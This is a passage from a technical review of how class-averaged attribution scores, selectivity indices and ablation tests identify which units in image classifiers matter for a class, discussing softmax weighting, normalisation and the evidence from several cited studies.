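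Newer work on other kinds of network supports the warning. Attribution patching is closely related to gradient times activation, but uses the difference in activation between two inputs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components of language models, though it still did better than the other fast methods they tried. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the method with exact interventions in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a high correlation in one network is weak evidence that the method will work in another.

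### What the softmax does to a class average

The two groups also explained different outputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the logit, while Leino and colleagues used the probability. The difference matters more for a class average than for a single image.

To see why, differentiate the softmax formula. Raising the class's own logit changes the numerator and the denominator, which gives $\partial p_c/\partial z_c = p_c(1 - p_c)$. Raising another logit $z_k$ changes only the denominator, which gives $\partial p_c/\partial z_k = -p_c\, p_k$. By the chain rule, the effect of unit $j$ on the probability is

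$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_j} = p_c(1-p_c)\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j} - \sum_{k \neq c} p_c\, p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j}.$$

Since the probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - p_c$, we can rewrite this as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_j} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j}\right).$$

The gradient of class $c$'s probability with respect to a unit is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ times a weighted average of the unit's effects on the logit differences between $c$ and each other class. Classes with higher probabilities get more weight in this average.

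The factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$ is 0.25 when the network gives the class a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 when it gives 0.99. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the factor approaches zero as the probability approaches one. On a single image it rescales all units equally, but in a class average it determines how much each image counts. If 90 of 100 panda images have a probability of 0.99 and ten have 0.5, and a unit separates the classes equally well on all of them, the ten uncertain images supply 74 per cent of the unit's average. A probability profile therefore mostly describes the pandas that the network is less certain about.

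*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives another consequence of the formula. If a unit raises all logits at the same rate, every difference in the sum is zero, and so is the unit's score. This is correct, because such a unit never changes a probability. A logit profile, however, gives the unit a large score for every class, so someone looking for shared units would rank it at the top even though it doesn't help distinguish the classes.

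*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a deliberate change to a classifier that adds the same amount to every logit. The amount depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stay the same. Grad-CAM, which weights channels by their gradients, then produces badly distorted heatmaps from the logits, but its heatmaps from the probabilities don't change. Lerma and Lucas point out that ordinary training could also produce two equally good networks whose logit heatmaps differ in this way.

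### Logits, probabilities and differences

Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because the part common to both logits cancels and images the network classifies confidently keep their full weight. However, the researcher has to choose a second class to compare against, and a unit that separates pandas from polar bears may not separate them from koalas. Leino and colleagues used such a comparison to explain why a network scored "sports car" above "convertible", and found that the most influential channel responded to the car's hard top. They used the difference between probabilities, though, so their attributions still shrink on confident images.

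Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the unit's mean contribution to all the logits, so they don't have to choose one rival class for comparison. This mean must be computed on the same images. Averaging the other rows of the relevance matrix would give the wrong quantity, because each of those rows measures how images of another class affect that class's own logit.

The score can also be the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient equals the gradient of the probability divided by $p_c$, so the weight of an image becomes $1 - p_c$. Lerma and Lucas tried this score in heatmaps and mostly saw no noticeable difference. This is expected for a method that uses the gradient at a single image, because dividing by $p_c$ only rescales the map, but in a class average the division changes the weight of every image.

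| Target output | Unit that raises all logits equally | Weight of an image in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Full score | Equal |
| Probability | Zero | $p_c(1-p_c)$, largest for uncertain images |
| Log-probability | Zero | $1-p_c$, largest for errors |
| Difference between two logits | Zero | Equal |
| Logit minus the mean logit | Zero | Equal |

Heatmap experiments disagree on whether logits or probabilities work better. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the dog in a picture of a cat and a boxer dog. The probability heatmap avoids this by subtracting the maps of other classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that logits locate the relevant region better. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose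 gradients vanish on confident images, and averaging gradients is one of those methods. For finding shared units, the logit minus the mean logit seems the best default, because it removes effects common to all classes without letting uncertain images dominate the average. However, it weights all rival classes equally, even implausible ones.

### Misclassified examples

The weights also determine how much the network's mistakes affect the profile. Suppose the network gives the panda class a probability of 0.99 for 90 panda images and 0.01 for another ten, which it misclassifies. With the probability as the target, all 100 images have the same weight, since $p_c(1 - p_c)$ is the same at 0.01 and 0.99. With the log-probability, the ten mistakes carry 92 per cent of the total weight.

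Lerma and Lucas restrict part of their analysis to correctly classified samples, to separate errors of prediction from errors of explanation. This restriction changes what a profile describes. In the toy network, the class's logit is 3 on the first image and −3 on the second. If the only other class has a logit fixed at zero, the network gets the second image wrong. Unit A's average gradient times activation is 1.5 over both images and 6 over the correctly classified one alone. Leaving out misclassified images makes the profile look more favourable because it removes the images on which units counted against the class. That is reasonable when studying how the network recognises pandas when it succeeds, but a study of how it responds to pandas in general should keep those images.

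The target class must be the same for every image in a class average. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the top predicted class, which makes sense for one image. Over a set of panda images, the same rule would mix scores for "panda" with scores for whatever classes the network mistook some pandas for.

### Signed and absolute averages

Positive and negative scores cancel in a signed average. Unit A's scores of 6 and −3 have a signed mean of 1.5 and an absolute mean of 4.5. The absolute mean measures how strongly the unit acts on the class in either direction, so it can't distinguish a unit that supports the class from one that opposes it.

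Noise also biases the absolute mean upward. If a unit's scores are pure noise around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the signed mean approaches zero as the number of images grows, but the absolute mean approaches about $0.8\sigma$ (for normally distributed noise). A unit with erratic scores can therefore outrank one with a small but steady effect.

Reporting both averages is more informative. Their ratio,

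$$\frac{\left|\sum_i s_j(x_i)\right|}{\sum_i \left|s_j(x_i)\right|},$$

is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and near 0 when they cancel. For unit A it is one third. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed the same kind of ratio across the filters of the sentiment model within a single sentence. Most values were far below 1, so even one prediction is the net result of many opposing effects. Leino and colleagues kept the sign in another way. To build a small classifier for one class, they selected the units with the most positive average influence and, separately, those with the most negative.

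### Pooling over positions

Positive and negative scores can also cancel when summed across the positions of a channel, as they did in the early layers of ResNet-50. Taking absolute values prevents this only if it is done before the sum, and the scores then no longer satisfy completeness.

The order of multiplying and adding matters too. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 0 at two positions, and gradients of 0 and 2. Multiplying at each position and then adding gives 0, which is right, because the channel is active only where it has no effect. Adding the activations and gradients separately and then multiplying the sums gives 4.

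Summing scores over positions instead of averaging them makes no difference within a layer, but it changes comparisons across layers. An early layer with a 56 by 56 map has 64 times as many positions as a late layer with a 7 by 7 map, so switching from sums to means lowers the early layer's scores by a factor of 64 relative to the late layer's.

### Normalising each example

Images with large scores dominate an average, whether or not they are typical. Dividing each image's scores by the sum of their absolute values gives every image the same total, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose two units score 2 and 8 on one image, and 0.9 and 0.1 on another. The raw averages are 1.45 and 4.05, so the second unit ranks higher. After normalisation the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, and the first unit ranks higher.

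Both orders are valid. The raw average describes the effect on the class's mean output, while the normalised average describes a unit's typical share of the activity on an image. Normalising each image's scores also removes the softmax factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which multiplies them all equally, so a probability profile no longer depends mainly on uncertain images.

Dividing by the signed sum is riskier. If the scores are 5 and −4, the sum is 1 and the shares are 500 and −400 per cent. The shares grow without limit as the sum approaches zero.

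The Normalized Relevance Measure, a recent framework built from LRP, fixes the signed sum of relevance in each layer (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026, *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*). Its basic element is a walk, a route through the network that passes through one neuron in each layer. The relevance at the output is normalised to sum to one, and every neuron passes on exactly what it received, in proportional shares as under the basic LRP rule. A walk's relevance is the product of the shares along it and the relevance of the output where it ends, and the relevances of all walks sum to one. A neuron's relevance is the sum over the walks that pass through it, and a channel's is the sum over its positions. The total is therefore one in every layer, which makes scores from different layers comparable.

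The framework can also score combinations, such as the walks that pass through one channel in an early layer and another in a later one. Most of the experiments test these joint scores. For two sets of units, Xiong and colleagues measured the true joint contribution by removing each set alone and then both:

$$F - F_{\setminus 1} - F_{\setminus 2} + F_{\setminus 1,2}.$$

In a small network for handwritten digits, the joint score had a correlation of 0.947 with this quantity for pairs of neurons, compared with 0.457 for the sum of the two neurons' ordinary LRP scores. For triples that included an input pixel, the correlations were 0.447 for the joint score and 0.010 for the sum. For pairs of channels in VGG16, over 100 ImageNet images, they were 0.528 and 0.0005. With clusters of neurons instead of channels, the joint score had only a small advantage, 0.399 against 0.332. The comparison is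 somewhat uneven, because a sum of separate scores isn't designed to detect interactions.

In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues tested normalisation itself on a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. They trained it on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. The normalised scores singled out step 80. Without normalisation, the scores for the earliest steps became enormous, because relevance grew each time it passed back through the network.

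For a class profile of a single layer, the gain is probably smaller. Most common LRP rules already approximately preserve the total, and rescaling the output relevance doesn't change the ranking of units on one image. Rescaling does change how much each image contributes to an average, but one image can still dominate. For example, if the signed shares on each image sum to one, they could be 5 and −4 on one image and 0.6 and 0.4 on the next, and the first image would dominate the average. Xiong and colleagues score each input separately and do not test averages over a class.

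## Relevance to a class compared with response to a class

Averaging activations is simpler than averaging attributions because it needs no gradients. A researcher runs pictures of one class, such as pandas, through the network and notes which units are most active on average. Some studies have built small classifiers from highly active units, and others have used average activations to search for units that categories share. The average activation measures how strongly a unit responds to a class, but not how the rest of the network uses that response.

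Relevance and response are easiest to separate in the last hidden layer, where a unit's average gradient times activation for a logit is its mean activation times its weight to that logit. The mean activation is the response, and the weight determines how the response affects the logit. For example, a unit for white fur might have a mean activation of 5 on polar bears, 4 on pandas and 0 on everything else. It responds strongly to pandas, but a high activation is better evidence for a polar bear, so training may give the unit a negative weight to the panda logit. If that weight is −0.5, the unit's relevance to pandas is −2.

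In earlier layers the gradient varies from image to image. The average of activation times gradient then equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, so the mean activation is even less informative about relevance.

### The class selectivity index

A common measure of response is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation across all the other classes. The index is

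$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

The class selectivity index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 6 on pandas and 2 on the other classes has an index of $(6-2)/(6+2) = 0.5$. Adding 10 to every activation would lower the index to $4/28$, or about 0.14, although the unit would separate the classes just as well.

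Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. When there are many classes, the index also distinguishes poorly between units that prefer one class and units that prefer several. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to no others has an index of 0.8 if there are ten classes, but 0.998 if there are a thousand. A high index therefore doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one class. The index also doesn't depend on the weights leading out of the unit, so changing them would change the network's outputs but not the index.

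### Tuning and gradients in VGG-16

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, measured both how units respond to a class and how the network uses them for that class. They wanted to know whether attention in the brain works by boosting the cells that prefer what a person is looking for. They used VGG-16 as a model of the visual system, with 20 ImageNet categories such as toaster, bathtub and artichoke.

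Their measure of response is the tuning value,

$$f_{cj} = \frac{\bar a_{cj} - \bar a_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\bar a_{cj}$ is the channel's mean activation on 35 images of the category, and $\bar a_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over all 700 images. A tuning value of 1 means that the category raises the channel's mean activation by one standard deviation. Unlike the selectivity index, it stays the same when every activation rises by a constant.

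To measure use, they overlaid pairs of images from different categories. For each category, they took 35 merged images and computed the gradient of the classification error with respect to every channel, then reversed its sign and averaged it over positions and images. Since the error was the cross-entropy, the result is the average gradient of the category's log-probability. The log-probability gives the most weight to images that the network gets wrong, and merged images are hard to classify.

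Every channel then had 20 tuning values and 20 gradient values. The correlation between them, averaged over channels, rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late ones. These correlations were above chance, but even at 0.5, tuning accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the gradients. In the last four convolutional layers, some channels with tuning values above 1 had weak or negative gradients. When the gradient is negative, raising the channel's activation makes the network less likely to choose a category that the channel strongly prefers, as with the white-fur unit.

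Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. Averages over 35 images are noisy, which lowers correlations. The tuning values also came from ordinary images, while the gradients came from merged ones. Gradient times activation would probably follow tuning more closely than the gradient alone, because it includes the activation. It would not remove the disagreement about sign on any one image, because a ReLU activation is never negative and so cannot reverse the gradient's sign.

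In a second experiment, Lindsay and Miller trained new output layers on pictures of striped gratings. One layer detected whether a given orientation was present, and another named the colour of the grating with that orientation. The channels' orientation tuning was the same in both tasks, but their gradients for the two tasks were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated.

### Steering the network by tuning or by gradient

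Lindsay and Miller used each measure to steer the network, to find out which is the better guide to its behaviour. They replaced the output layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one per category, trained them on ordinary images, and tested them on merged pairs of pictures and grids of four. Without steering, the classifiers were right 64.4 per cent of the time on merged images and 55.6 per cent on grids, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

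Attention to a category multiplied each channel's activation by $1 + \beta f_{cj}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of attention. This boosted channels that preferred the category and suppressed those that didn't. Applying it at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on merged images and 22.8 on grids.

The researchers replaced the tuning values with new gradients, computed from the yes-or-no classifiers using 45 images per category, so that the values pointed towards better detection. Both methods reached the same peak gain in the last layers. Gradients did better in the middle layers, significantly so in layers 5 to 8 for merged images and 5 to 9 for grids. These are best-case gains for both methods, since the researchers picked the most successful strength for each layer and category.

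Recordings from later layers suggest why. Boosting the channels tuned to an orientation in one layer did not necessarily boost the channels tuned to it in the next, so the effect faded on its way to the output. When gradients guided the changes to an early layer, those changes looked little like tuning, but by the final layer the channels that preferred the orientation were clearly more active. Mean activations are thus a reasonable guide to how the network uses a channel near the output, but a poor one in earlier layers. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites the weak correlation as a warning to neuroscientists, who often infer a cell's role from its tuning.

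### Whether selective units matter

Morcos and colleagues ablated three image classifiers by zeroing one unit at a time and measuring the change in loss over the whole test set. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. However, selectivity rises towards the output, while ablations near the input did more damage, and these trends would produce a negative correlation on their own. When the correlation was computed layer by layer, it was mostly confined to early layers and absent in later ones.

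The results were similar when they replaced the index with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes. They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods that rely on such units to understand networks may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but recorded the loss of accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, has a channel that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy changed little because it is averaged over all classes, so a loss of 23 points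 in one class lowers it by only 0.06. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes somewhat exaggerates the effect of removing a channel, because some class will always do worse by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the channels with random directions, which are mixtures of all the channels in a layer. Removing a random direction harmed its worst-hit class less than removing a channel did, so the specialisation belongs to the channels. They also removed channels in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than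 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

The data confirmed that a channel's selectivity doesn't predict a large overall loss. Selectivity did predict the loss in the worst-hit class, which was larger for more selective channels. Identifying that class was harder. A simple classifier given a channel's selectivity for every class named the worst-hit one correctly for 38 per cent of channels in networks it had not seen, far more often than guessing among the 365 classes would.

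A language-model experiment also found that contrast between inputs matters. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off 28 neurons, about 0.006 per cent of the total, reduced performance by 17.8 per cent when the neurons chosen were those whose average impact scores differed most between a target task and random inputs. Switching off those with the highest average impact had a negligible effect.

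### Training for and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that single-unit ablation can't settle whether networks need selective units. If several units do the same job, removing one changes little, however important the job is. Ablation also removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it, so it can't reveal whether the network could have learned to do without. They therefore changed the training loss to

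$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean selectivity index, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

A moderate penalty on selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent, while mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. When selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered the accuracy of ResNet18 at every strength tested, to about 25 per cent at a high setting.

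The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations, averaged over layers, also fell as the penalty grew. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the network may have kept its selectivity in combinations of units close to the output.

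Later work complicates the conclusion that selectivity is unnecessary. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units in ResNet-50 appear in the first few passes through the training data and then partly recede. Suppressing them early prevented the network from training well, while suppressing them late had little effect on final accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with the gains in ResNet18, though the two studies used different networks and datasets.

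The main findings about trained networks are compatible. Removing the bed channel can greatly affect accuracy on bedrooms while barely changing overall accuracy, and a differently trained network might recognise bedrooms without any such channel. The broader conclusions go beyond this evidence. Morcos and colleagues based their warning about selective units on overall loss, which changes little when performance drops on only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues call selective units crucial for recognising specific classes, which is true of the networks they tested but not necessarily of image classifiers in general.

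A relevance profile describes one class, so an ablation test of the profile should measure the network's output for that class. A test that measured overall accuracy would make the bed channel look unimportant, even in the profile for bedrooms.

### Similar activations, different uses

Selectivity compares one unit's responses to different classes. A related mistake is to compare the responses of different units and treat those with similar activations as redundant. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels for buttons and keys, which were grouped by how similarly they activated on a set of reference images. Someone simplifying the network might have merged all four into a single "button" concept.

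The round-button channels and the keyboard channel had relevance of opposite signs for both "remote control" and "laptop computer". The fourth channel was active on both images but had almost no relevance to either class. It was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". The evidence for the first two classes comes from example images rather than class averages, so it shows that channels with similar activations can play different roles, but not how often they do.

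The same difference affects how researchers work out what a channel detects. They usually look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead look at the images on which it has the most relevance. For a group of channels that responded to a watermark in a photograph of a safe, the most activating images suggested that the channels detected white strokes, but the most relevant images showed that the network used them mainly for white strokes in written characters.

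Research on language models draws a similar distinction using sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features that mainly analyse the input from features that mainly affect the output. Some features fit neither description. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature can direct the model's attention from one word to another without corresponding to any recognisable word in the input or output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which strengthening a feature had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended effect.

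### Weight size as a proxy for importance

Engineers who prune networks often judge importance by the size of the weights, which requires no data. For a channel, they usually use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its filter's weights. Zhou and colleagues found that removing channels with larger norms caused larger losses, both overall and in the most affected class. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between the norm and selectivity in their ImageNet network, and a negative correlation in their CIFAR-10 network.

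The norm is a single number per channel, the same for every class, so it can't show which class the channel matters for. Like the average gradient, it also depends on each unit's scale, which can change without affecting the network's outputs.

For individual weights, size is a weaker guide to importance. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so its results don't apply directly to units. The study ranked the weights of image classifiers by absolute value and by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only about 25 per cent of their weights, compared with the 10 per cent expected if the rankings were unrelated.

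Large weights did matter as a group. Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth of the weights in a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. When Chen and colleagues removed groups of weights from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and retrained the rest, the damage that retraining could not repair was concentrated in a narrow band around the largest 0.1 per cent. They acknowledge that the overlap figure is less certain, because removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by hardly more than noise.

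## Tests of whether a class profile holds for the class's members

A class profile can be accurate as an average and still be a poor guide to individual images. The pelican profile might rank a unit for open water near the top, even though many photographs of pelicans show no water. Researchers use three kinds of test to look for such failures. A removal test switches units off in the order the profile ranks them and measures the damage, to see whether the network depends on them. A retention test keeps only the highest-ranked units and switches off the rest, to see whether those units are enough on their own. A retraining test fits a new classifier to the activations of the highest-ranked units, to see whether those activations carry information about the class.

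### The class order and each image's own order

Leino and colleagues ran a removal test on the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, using five ImageNet classes picked at random. For each image, they set units to zero in decreasing order of influence and recorded how the output for the predicted class fell. They did this once with the units ordered by that image's own gradients, and once with the units ordered by distributional influence, the gradient averaged over the class. They then repeated the comparison for pixels, which they ranked by integrated gradients.

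An image's own order has an advantage because it uses information about that image. If the class order lowers the output nearly as much, the units that matter on average also tend to matter on the individual images. For internal units, the output dropped steeply under both orders, with a very small gap between them. The gap was much larger for pixels, as expected, because a pelican's beak can appear anywhere in the image but activates the same beak detector.

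The position of the layer probably explains part of the difference too. Only one layer of ReLUs separates these units from the logits, so the orders for any two images will be somewhat similar. The effect of a pixel passes through fifteen layers of ReLUs and varies far more. To separate this explanation from a real similarity among pelicans, one could average the gradient of the pelican output over images of all classes and remove units in that order. If this did as much damage as the class order, the class would explain little of the small gap. Leino and colleagues report no such control. Their curves are also averages over images and classes, which could hide a minority of images that the class order fits badly.

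Leino and colleagues give one example of a bad fit, from a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. On a class 5 image that the network classified correctly, the influences closely followed the average order for class 5. On another class 5 image, which the network wrongly put in class 1, the influences did not follow the average order for class 1. They suggest that such a mismatch could reveal when a network gives an answer for an unusual reason. Two images are too few to tell how often this would work.

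### Strong and weak units in a face-recognition network

Lo, Cohen and Ding (2015) ran an earlier removal test in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their "prediction gradient" is the gradient of each output with respect to a unit, and their "class gradient" is its average over the images of a class. The average would be meaningless if images of the same person produced very different patterns, so they first compared three images of each of three people. The patterns looked similar for the same person.

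The network was deliberately small, with 23 channels in three convolutional layers, and had learned to recognise 15 people. Lo and colleagues picked five of these people and, for each, removed channels one at a time, starting with the strongest for that person. The network stopped recognising one person after four removals and another only after eight. After ten, the error was close to 100 per cent for all five. Removing the ten weakest channels instead left the error over all 15 people below 25 per cent.

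The ranking therefore separated useful channels from useless ones, but it is weaker evidence that the profiles were specific to each person. The same two channels came last for all five people, and removing the ten strongest channels for any one of them almost completely disabled the network for everyone. Lo and colleagues also combined each channel's gradients with a norm, the square root of the sum of squares. This discards the sign, so opposing channels are ranked alongside supporting ones. They also tested on the whole dataset, including the images used to train the network.

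### Single-class classifiers from a few units

For their retention test, Leino and colleagues turned VGG16 into yes-or-no classifiers, which they call "experts". To build each one, they averaged the gradient of a class's probability over images of the class, again in the first fully connected layer. They kept the $\alpha$ units with the most positive averages and the $\beta$ units with the most negative, and set the others to zero. The rest of the network then ran as usual. The answer was yes if the class had the highest output, and no otherwise. They tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and chose the pair with the best recall, the share of the class's images that the classifier recognises. For comparison, they built classifiers from units ranked by average activation.

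| Class | Original network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, was 1.0 in every case. The best influence-based classifiers used less than a quarter of the layer's units, and about 41 units, or 1 per cent of the layer, could be enough to match the original network. Activation-based classifiers needed at least half of the layer to match it, and very small ones recognised no images. Leino and colleagues conclude that a few influential units capture the "essence" of a class.

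The smaller classifier's high recall is a reason to doubt that the set of units captures how the original network handles chainsaws, because a set that did would also reproduce the network's mistakes. The original network recognises 14 per cent of the chainsaw images and the smaller classifier 71 per cent, so the two disagree on at least 57 per cent of them.

Another, easier way to raise recall for a class is to delete the evidence for other classes. Suppose that on a photograph of a chainsaw, one unit adds 3 to the chainsaw logit and another adds 4 to the lawn mower logit, so the network classifies the photograph as a lawn mower. Deleting the second unit changes the classification to chainsaw, although the evidence for a chainsaw is the same as before. On a photograph of a lawn mower, the chainsaw unit might add 1 and the lawn mower unit 4, so the same deletion makes the network classify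 this photograph as a chainsaw too. A search for the best recall will favour settings that leave out units that add evidence for other classes.

Later experiments confirm that such side effects occur. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted 70 per cent of a vision transformer's weights, then restored selected weights to repair one class at a time. When the weights were selected using signed gradients in the damaged network, the network began to assign images of other classes to the repaired class, with increases of 60 to 88 percentage points. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" from an audio network improved its results for "country" and "pop". *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) used the method of Leino and colleagues to remove weakly predictive features from models and so remedy their bias towards one class.

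A precision of 1.0 would answer the objection if the test set included many images of lawn mowers and similar objects, but Leino and colleagues do not state what it contained. Even the original network would probably make at least one false identification across the five classes on the full ImageNet validation set, which has 49,950 images outside each class. If the test set contained only chainsaws, any classifier that identified at least one image as a chainsaw would have a precision of 1.0.

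The paper also doesn't mention using separate images to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the best recall may be partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from .14 to .71, but it could matter for park benches, where the two selection methods differ by only .08. The paper compared selection by influence only with selection by activation, which cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Random units, or units influential for another class, would have been informative controls. The results support influence over activation as a way to find units that favour a class, but they don't establish that the network normally recognises the class through those units.

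### Twenty units for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They scored each class by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the network recognises the class and how often it correctly rejects other scenes. False positives lower this score, so a network that always answered "ski resort" would score only 50 per cent.

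One study zeroed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer separately, instead of averaging gradients, and ranked the channels by how much accuracy the network lost on the class. It computed the ranking on training images and tested it on other images. The four most important channels for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
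|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across the network's classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. If the network rarely mislabels other scenes as ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts, and 53.5 per cent means it recognises about 7 per cent. So most of the ski resorts the network had recognised depended on the same 20 channels. Different photographs may still have depended on different channels within that group, perhaps one on the snow channel and another on the houses channel.

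This test is better evidence for a class-level ranking than the recall of the single-class classifiers, because it uses new images, covers all 365 classes and combines removal with retention. Zhou and colleagues had already run the random control in a similar network, where removing random channels made almost no difference. However, the ranking came from ablation, so to support an averaged attribution score in the same way, researchers would have to repeat the test using that score's ranking.

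Bau and colleagues also found that removing the least important channels could raise a class's accuracy. In a retention test that only compares accuracy before and after removal, this gain would count as a success for the retained units, even though some of it comes from removing the other channels.

### Training a new classifier on the selected units

Dhamdhere and colleagues used a retraining test to compare four scores. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: five breeds of dog, five kinds of water vessel and two random sets. Each label had about 50 images, of which 30 served for selection and training and 20 for testing. For each score, they combined the values of every filter over the training images of a label, and then picked the filters with the highest value for any of the five labels. A simple linear classifier learned to tell the five labels apart from these filters alone.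 Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. These are the accuracies over all four sets:

| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Internal influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |

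Conductance leads clearly with five filters, but with 20 its lead over gradient times activation shrinks to 3.4 points, about 14 images out of 400, which could easily be chance. Results also vary widely between sets. For the five random labels including meerkat and cheeseburger, five conductance filters gave 88.10 per cent, compared with 67.86 for gradient times activation. For water vessels, conductance gave only 48.78 per cent and influence 45.12, and with 15 filters influence was slightly ahead. Similar classes are harder to tell apart, perhaps because the filters that matter most for a canoe also matter for other boats.

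"Influence" is again the path average, so its scores provide little evidence about a class average of gradients. There is also no result for random filters to show how much of the 68.85 per cent depends on careful selection.

A more basic limitation is that the new classifier learns its own weights. White fur might lower the original network's score for pandas but raise the new classifier's. Good accuracy therefore shows that the selected filters contain information about the class, but not that the original network uses it. This makes response and relevance harder to separate in this test than in removal, so it is more striking that average activation, the measure of response, did worst. This is probably because filters that are highly active on every image have high averages for every label and don't help to tell the labels apart.

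### How redundancy hides a unit

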